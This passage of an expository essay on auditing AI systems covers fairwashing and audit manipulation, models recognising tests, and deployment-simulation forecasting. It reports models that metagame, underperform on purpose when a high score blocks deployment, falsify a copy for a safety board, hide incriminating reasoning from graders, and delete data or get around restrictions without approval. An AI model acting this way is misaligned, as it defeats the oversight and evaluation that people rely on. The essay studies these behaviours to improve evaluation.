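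But simulated users can be a poor guide to real ones, as Bean's simulated patients were. In *PRISM-X*, the models were more sycophantic than human users but less sycophantic than simulated ones, so the simulation got even the direction of the feedback wrong. Simulated and real conversations may become less alike as they go on, which is a serious problem for a method meant to study long conversations. Simulation can be used to compare how models reply to the same kind of pressure, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people will end up in a spiral.

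A staged release uses real people, but it has to be designed to measure the feedback between them and the system. Developers should assign each user to one version for weeks or months, since switching users back and forth would mix the versions' effects, as may have happened in Los Angeles. They should also compare users' later messages across versions for signs that people have become more isolated or more certain of something false, because relying on approval ratings alone would repeat the mistake made with GPT-4o.

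Even this design would miss feedback that occurs through training, because ratings from both groups of users may be used to train the next model that everyone gets. To detect that feedback, a developer could train one version with user ratings and one without, and compare them on the same kinds of users over several rounds of training. This is expensive, but a company that already trains several candidates for each release could do it occasionally.

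### How strong the evidence of lasting harm is

There is fairly good evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain in the short term, and that users like such replies. The evidence of lasting harm is much weaker. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* cites almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which long conversations with chatbots led people to become very confident in outlandish beliefs. Some of these people may have been seriously harmed. But these cases have no comparison group, and some people develop delusions without a chatbot. The cases also can't be used to calculate a rate, because many others probably never reach the organization. The large number of ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't establish that chatbots cause lasting harm either, since people who are already ill also use them.

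Chat logs can show the order of events, such as whether the user or the chatbot introduced a false idea and how the other responded. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of real conversations in this way. But logs can't show what the user would have come to believe without the chatbot. To learn that, a study would have to compare similar people who used different versions of the chatbot and follow them after the conversations ended.

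## Systems and developers that adapt to the test

A company that could lose business over a bad audit result has a reason to prepare for the audit, and a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Either way, the results can be accurate for the cases tested but wrong about others.

### A company that knows the sample

An employer's program might select 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the employer knows that the auditor will check exactly these 400 applications, it can raise the ratio to 0.8 by selecting 18 more of the women. This changes 4.5% of the answers in the sample and none elsewhere. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes this as the best strategy for a dishonest company that wants its answers to look fair but stay close to its real ones.

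An auditor who has an independent idea of whom a sensible program would select may notice odd choices. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) cites earlier work in which such knowledge helped under certain conditions if the auditor kept it private, but not if it was public. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who can query the system only through a single audit interface can't detect manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. Comparing the audit's answers with the decisions real applicants received could expose such manipulation.

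The company can also wait until the audit is over and then replace the model. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a program selects four of six people in one group and two of six in the other, a gap of one-third in selection rates. The company then switches to a program that selects five from the first group and one from the second. The gap doubles to two-thirds, even though the new program gives the same answer for everyone the auditor checked.

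Verma and colleagues also calculate how far a company can always go. Let N be the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor checks, and s the size of the larger group. Then

possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s

Suppose the program selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by rejecting those 240 women and selecting the other 700 men, so N is 940. If the auditor checks 500 people, the gap can still grow by (940 − 500)/1,000, or 44 percentage points, even if the auditor picked the best 500 to check.

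This is a worst case, because it assumes that the company wants the largest possible disparity and that its model can memorize any set of answers. A real employer mostly wants good workers. When Verma and colleagues tried ordinary classifiers, the gap grew less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing test cases protects an auditor from manipulation better than random sampling, because the auditor can't infer anything about one answer from the others. Their experiments confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit robustly. They conclude that regulators need more than query access.

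An auditor could instead sample decisions that the company has already made and can no longer change, but this requires genuine records. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which outside researchers had trouble getting them. Such problems can ruin research even when they are not deliberate. During a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies delivered data late, with errors, or not at all.

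### Explanations that make a system look fair

Companies may also have to explain their decisions, and they can mislead an auditor with an explanation without knowing the audit sample. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company keeps its unfair model and shows the auditor a short list of rules that supposedly describes it.

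The researchers wrote a program that searches for suitable rules. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement with the real model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. A higher β produces fairer rules that describe the model less accurately, and a higher λ produces shorter lists.

On US census data, the real model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best list of rules agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 0.058. The program could also explain individual decisions. For each of the 2,634 rejected women the researchers considered, it found rules that produced the same rejection and showed no unfairness among similar people.

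For data on criminal defendants in Florida, the best rules cut the gap from 0.17 to 0.08 but agreed with the model on only 74.8% of cases. An auditor who compared them with the real decisions would find that about one in four didn't match. Checking decisions about more people might not expose a misleading explanation, though. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, that such explanations can also fit decisions about people outside the group for which the company created them. The safest course for an auditor is to measure the gap in the decisions themselves and treat the explanation as a separate claim.

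### Picking the version that passes

A developer can manipulate an audit without giving false answers or explanations. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters by hand from training many models and presenting the most favorable one. An auditor with the training code and data can discover hand edits, but an auditor who repeats the training of the chosen model will get the same model and find nothing wrong.

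An employer that tests enough programs can find one that passes by chance alone. Suppose it trains 20 programs, each with a true impact ratio of 0.75, and measures each ratio with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, there is about a 97% chance that at least one program will measure 0.8 or higher, and the highest measured ratio will average about 0.84. If the employer measured that top program again on a new sample, its ratio would average about 0.75. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests that companies register their plans in advance, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they disclosed the whole search.

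AI developers also train several candidates for a release and compare their test scores, usually for good reasons. But a score used to choose the winner tends to be too favorable, so the developer should run a new test on the winner before publishing a result.

### How a frontier model can outperform its real behavior

There are three ways in which a frontier model may come to do better on a test than in use:

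- The developer optimizes for the test, either in training or by choosing the version with the best score.
- Test questions or answers get into the training data, possibly by accident.
- The model recognizes the test and behaves differently.

Optimization and leaked test data can also improve a hiring formula's audit results. But the formula can't recognize an audit, because it gives the same application the same score whether an auditor or an applicant sent it. Volkswagen deliberately gave its diesel cars the ability to recognize tests. US regulators announced in 2015 that the cars' software detected official emissions tests and ran full pollution controls only during them. A language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

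New prompts of the same kind can reveal optimization for the test and leaked prompts. If 300 of 1,000 test prompts leaked into the training data, and a model handles all of those safely but only 90% of the others, it scores 93%. On 1,000 new prompts it would score about 90%. New prompts are much less useful when a model can recognize a test, since it can recognize them as a test too.

### Tests are easy to recognize

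In their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues also measured how recognizable traditional tests are. They collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 taking these tests and talking to real users, and asked a separate copy of the model to label each transcript as a test or real use. Another AI grader searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for metagaming, which here means reasoning about how somebody oversees or grades the model. Finally, they counted how often GPT-5.2 explicitly stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test.

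| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Explicit awareness of an alignment test | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The tests, some public and some private, included exam questions and programming tasks. The detector did as well on private tests as on public ones, so leaked questions can't explain its success. Its reasoning suggests that it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

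The detector's accuracy doesn't show that GPT-5.2 acted on this knowledge. The detector had the full transcript and a direct question, whereas the model taking the test had a task to do. Recognition can affect that model's behavior only if it identifies a possible test without being asked and then acts differently as a result.

Two invented models show how much depends on this. Both recognize 98.9% of tests and mistake 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Model P misbehaves in 2% of all conversations, whatever it takes them for. Model Q misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of the others. Their rates are

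Model P: 2% in tests, 2% in real use

Model Q: 1.1% × 2% ≈ 0.02% in tests, 94.6% × 2% ≈ 1.9% in real use

The detector would give identical results for P and Q, but Q's test would understate its misbehavior by a factor of almost 90.

Written reasoning gives some evidence of which kind of model a developer has. Graders judged that awareness or metagaming had affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But a model may act on something that never appears in its written reasoning.

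### Reasoning about the grader

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced where this reasoning comes from. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This stage aimed only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training.

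During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model explicitly recognized that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. The increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning, because it also occurred in a test where the reasoning length hardly changed.

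The incentives in a test mattered too. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Several measures of its awareness of the test rose significantly during training. These measures showed no such rise when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

More metagaming didn't consistently lead to better behavior. In one scenario, the model answered a private survey about how much power it wanted and then had to give a safety board a copy. It reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also correctly recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it will get a reward for obeying a harmful instruction, so it behaves worse in the test than it usually does.

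The later alignment training had mixed effects. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of its reasoning. But in the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

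A model may adjust to its testers to please them rather than to pursue a hidden goal. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. In GPT-OSS-20b, a small OpenAI model, strengthening internal features related to sycophancy increased awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. The error in a test score is the same whatever the motive, but the motive may affect what the model does when nobody seems to be grading it.

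### What happens when developers suppress awareness

Developers can alter a model's internal processing to check whether awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt described an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation. The researchers subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction associated with being tested, then weakened that direction while the model took its usual alignment tests.

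They tried four such directions. As a control, they used directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. The contrast between testing and conversation had the clearest effect. The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. It behaved worse than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the increase came from the model cooperating with users' harmful requests and with harmful system prompts. The model became only slightly more prone to deceive users unprompted or to seek power. Misbehavior stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Scores on biology questions didn't change significantly, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was hiding its knowledge there.

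Anthropic offers two explanations for the extra cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with harm in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognizes a misuse attempt, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real attempts.

A third possibility is that the intervention weakened refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a direction found this way may overlap with the one that controls refusals. Misbehavior would then rise even if the model's awareness had nothing to do with it. This fits the results for Opus 4.6 well, because the largest increases were in cases where a model is supposed to refuse. The trains can't rule this out, since they have nothing to do with refusal.

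The near-zero results are also less reassuring than they look, because the intervention didn't fully suppress the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for awareness that the model hadn't mentioned, using a tool that describes a model's activations in words. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic found very high rates of such awareness before the intervention and fairly high ones afterward.

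This measure could overstate how often the model was aware of being tested, because it counted a run as aware if any of 50 sampled points suggested awareness. If each point had a 2% false alarm rate and errors were independent, 64% of unaware runs would be counted as aware. The experiment therefore shows that weakening these directions didn't lead to blackmail, but not that Opus 4.6 would refrain if it were convinced the situation was real.

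Later Claude models gave mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Opus 4.6. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behavior more than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but released the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. It describes the effects on behavior so far as modest but worth watching.

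### How far to trust a good result

Evaluators disagree about whether a good result can be trusted when the model may know it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agrees with Anthropic that awareness isn't distorting the results much "yet", but expects later Opus models to recognize tests better and say so less often.

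Suppression experiments such as the one on Opus 4.6 are the best evidence that the distortion is small, but they probably can't measure its full size. If suppression removes only part of the awareness, the change in behavior is only part of the effect. In an invented example, a model recognizes 95% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of them. After suppression, it recognizes 60% and misbehaves in 2%. Then

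effect of recognizing a test = (2% − 1%) / (0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

rate with no recognition = 1% + 0.95 × 2.9 ≈ 3.7%

Misbehavior doubled in the experiment, but it would nearly quadruple if the model never recognized a test. This estimate assumes that suppression affects behavior only by making the model less aware of being tested. If suppression also weakens refusals directly, the 3.7% estimate is too high.

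Present evidence does not justify discarding every good result. In Opus 4.6, suppression had little effect on most of what Anthropic measured, and capability scores seem especially robust. But a low rate of blackmail in an obviously artificial scenario is not strong evidence about real use, and the model's apparent awareness of being tested weakens it further. Where suppression did change behavior, as with misuse in Opus 4.6 and deception in Opus 4.7, developers should report the rates with and without it and treat the higher one as a plausible estimate for real use.

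Comparisons between models also need care, because awareness of being tested may distort one model's results more than another's. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures, but it also showed more of this awareness. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the awareness, although its effects on Sonnet 5's behavior were modest, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

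### When a model takes reality for a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured, explicit awareness of an alignment test would appear about 18,000 times in 100 million samples of real traffic. The mistake is harmless, or even helpful, if the model behaves better when it thinks somebody is grading it. But it is dangerous if the model concludes that its actions have no real consequences, as happened when Anthropic's models attacked real systems during misconfigured exercises.

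Awareness of being tested can therefore bias results in either direction. A model may be unusually careful if it suspects it is being graded, or unusually reckless if it suspects it is in a simulation. More realistic tests, such as deployment simulations, reduce both measurement errors, but a model in real use may still decide that its surroundings are fake.

An evaluator can check whether a model has this problem by running the same task with different statements about whether it is a test and comparing the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) provides some evidence on which statements work. The researchers trained a model to produce a marker whenever it believed it was being tested. The marker became more common when they told the model it was being tested, and almost disappeared when they told it that it wasn't. Telling the model it was in deployment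 had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model already in use. An evaluator who relied on that wording might therefore see no change in behavior only because the model still believed it was being tested.

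## Forecasting behavior from real conversations

An auditor can test a hiring program on real applications the employer already has, instead of inventing applicants. Amsterdam did a similar test before piloting Smart Check, running the model on a year of past welfare applications. Deployment simulation, a method from researchers at OpenAI, tests a chatbot in much the same way. It gives an unreleased model conversations that people had with an earlier model and counts how often the new model's replies break the rules.

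The comparison isn't exact. A job application is finished before the program reads it, so an auditor can give the same file to any program. A conversation includes the earlier model's replies, so the new model has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if it had been used from the start.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

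1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the real product as closely as possible.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds anything important from that search to its list, fixes the instructions for an AI grader in each category, and counts. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
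5. After release, the same graders count the same categories in real traffic, and the developer compares the two numbers.

OpenAI's tests that use hard prompts have no equivalent of the fifth step, because nobody expects their failure rates to match those in real use. A simulated rate is a forecast, so it can be wrong. If the forecast is 20 per 100,000 and the real rate is 30, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

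### Three forecasts

The researchers tried the method on three releases, forecasting GPT-5.1's behavior from conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.2's from conversations with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4's from conversations with GPT-5.2. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations they analyzed were with GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of misbehavior, 11 were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

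The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed their forecasts and scoring rules in a public registry on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on April 20. This was after the release but, by their account, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects that the graders look for, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

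### Which way the rates moved

Before a release, a developer mostly wants to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which exist for nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, this gave 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

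Three of the hard prompts' six misses were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Extremism is also so rare in real traffic (below 5 per 100,000 replies in every release) that a few replies can multiply its rate. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 right out of 10, against 7 for the hard prompts. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts got 9 right and the simulation got 8. Those changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

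Most of this evidence also comes from the retrospective forecasts. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 comparisons involve GPT-5.4. The simulation correctly predicted all four, and the hard prompts correctly predicted two.

### A tie with the assumption of no change

A forecast that assumes no change and reuses the previous model's real rates is harder to beat. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

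| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation came closer to the real rate than assuming no change did. In the first row, the forecast was almost exact even though lying about tools more than tripled. In the last three rows, a developer would have predicted more accurately by reusing the old rates.

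The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 21 times too low and well below GPT-5.2's rate, while the real rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Their preregistered score penalizes a forecast according to how surprising it makes the real count. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag a share k of real replies, the penalty is

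−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals k. The simulation had a lower penalty than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

The average depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and leaving out fabricated facts would have put it ahead. The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000, a copying error for 267.7. The simulation was narrowly ahead with the wrong number, and the researchers corrected it even though this hurt their own method.

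Williams and colleagues attribute the tie partly to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation predicted the new real rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A simulation is therefore most useful when a developer has reason to expect a new model to behave differently, for example after a change in training.

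The reported correlation between forecast and real rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 pairs of category and release. But any method that puts the categories in roughly the right order will get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

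The simulation did better than rates derived from the hard prompts, with a lower penalty in 6 of 9 categories and a p-value of 0.047. But to turn a test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line to only three earlier models in each category. For help with nonviolent crime, where GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the hard prompts, the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4. The researchers also corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

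### A poor imitation or different conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / simulated rate on its own conversations) × (simulated rate on its own conversations / real rate)

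The first ratio compares two simulations of the same model, so only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same release, and any difference comes from the simulation. Suppose the forecast is 24 per 100,000, the simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the real rate is 40:

24/40 = (24/20) × (20/40) = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

The old conversations make the forecast 20% too high, the imperfect simulation halves it, and the two errors partly cancel.

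The largest errors in the real data came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect imitation of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so imperfect simulation accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than the product uses, which they have since fixed.

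This is encouraging, since a company can improve its own software but can't stop its users from changing. But it mostly shows that conversations with GPT-5.2 were a good substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4, a similar product released a few months later.

A developer can reduce the first kind of problem before release by comparing one simulation with another. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5 per 100,000, far below the real 63.4. But a simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6, when that model's real rate was 56.0. The simulation evidently undercounted harassment for both models. Multiplying the old real rate by the simulated change gives

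56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54

which is much closer. As with the ratios in disparity audits, this works only if both rates are off by about the same factor, and in some of the other categories the adjustment made the forecast worse.

### Agents and imitation tools

Simulation is harder for an agent that edits files and sends requests. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is supposed to predict. But if the simulated tools return unrealistic results, the model's later actions may be unrealistic too.

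Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulation worked best when the second model had the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a third model the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model lacked this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

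The original record is useful partly because it includes things that went wrong. A dropped connection or a missing file often leads a model to misbehave, so a simulation in which every tool works would make the model look better behaved than it is. A commenter on the forum post adds that tool errors and other surprises also lead a model to mention that it may be in a test, both in real use and in simulations.

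The method has since predicted an increase in unwanted behavior, and the prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval, than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI called the absolute rates low. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi disagrees and puts the rate at which the model got around restrictions at about 0.25%, or one in 400 tasks. Whether that is low depends on the number of tasks. A company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would see about 25 such actions daily.

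OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks and found about half as many serious flags as for Sol. Astra's system card also reports that the model is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI judged misbehavior by reading the model's written reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, some of the improvement could come from misbehavior that the graders could no longer recognize. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Astra also did better in tests that counted actions, such as the attacks on planted flags.

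### Forecasts that nobody has checked

The fifth step is easy to skip because the model has already been released by then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included simulated rates, called the method experimental, and warned of biases that were sometimes significant. When GPT-5.6 followed less than three months later, OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. It promised to make such checks a priority.

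The harassment forecast was about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new version of the method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the apparent improvement must come from the change in measurement. thezvi complains more generally that too many measures in OpenAI's system cards are incompatible with those in earlier ones.

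Step five would require a developer to keep the old graders and rerun them after release, even if it has better ones by then. OpenAI has at least begun to publish another check, which compares the current model's simulated rates with its real ones. For GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

OpenAI developed the method, supplied the conversations, wrote the graders and scored the forecasts. The public registration and the corrections that went against the researchers' interests make the GPT-5.4 results more credible than those in an ordinary company report. But no outside group appears to have replicated them, and none could do so exactly without the private conversations.

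### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders do have some real conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the results with the real rates.

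Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The signal is real but weak for a regulator deciding whether a new model is worse than the last.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the others. WildChat is of little use for forecasting those six categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

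Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty (presenting a guess as a fact). This makes sense, because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew it was guessing.

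Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, were available for 11 of the models. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

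Sheahan and Carroll don't take this as proof that ordinary chats reveal high-stakes behavior, because Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on everyday faults, such as giving in to users too easily. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing the grader with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

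An outside auditor can therefore do a version of the first four steps, but not the fifth. Sheahan and Carroll know how inaccurate WildChat forecasts tend to be only because they could check them against the real rates. An auditor using WildChat on another company's model would have to assume similar errors, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

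### What the method still can't see

Deployment simulation helps most with the gap between test inputs and real ones. It also makes tests much harder to recognize, since GPT-5.2 labeled simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. It helps much less with choosing which outcome to measure.

The same graders count misbehavior before and after release, so their mistakes don't show up as forecasting errors. Suppose 10 in 100,000 replies encourage a delusion and the grader recognizes only half of them. The forecast and the count after release would both be 5, so the method would get a perfect score despite missing half the harmful replies. The health-care algorithm had the same problem with costs. thezvi makes a related objection that grading from a model's reasoning can reward models for hiding what they are doing or for not being aware of it.

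*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) suggests looking instead at how users respond, which can reveal failures missing from the graders' list. This should work well for errors that annoy people, but it would probably have worked badly for GPT-4o's flattery, which users rated highly.

Forecasting from real conversations also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI did not expect the experiments in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Developers could oversample risky conversations and give each one less weight to correct for it, as Williams and colleagues propose, but they would first have to know which conversations are risky.

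The search for new kinds of misbehavior is also limited by what the automated auditor notices. The researchers found no new type in GPT-5.4's real traffic, and they calculated what a search of 700,000 conversations could rule out. A new type that occurred in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the auditor notices everything that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this is a single success with a fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, which the auditor would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

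Using the latest conversations helps with gradual changes in what people ask, which can be large even within one release, but not with uses that don't exist yet. When OpenAI built an agent that could work on its own for much longer than earlier ones, there were no records of an agent working for that long. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't cover a sudden change in what a model can do, although such a change is one of the main reasons to test a new model.

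The forecasts also largely leave out feedback, because each conversation ends with one new reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. But the graders label one reply at a time, and the real rates for GPT-5.4 came from the second and third weeks after release, so neither the forecast nor the check against real rates would have included harm that built up over several months.

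## Who sets the test and what a pass certifies

A company that forecasts its own model's behavior chooses the conversations, writes the graders and decides what to publish. An outside auditor can take over some of those decisions, but usually only the ones the company gives up. The auditor then answers a narrow question, and customers may think the answer covers a much broader one. This happened with hiring software, where two vendors paid for audits before any law required them.

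### Two audits of hiring software

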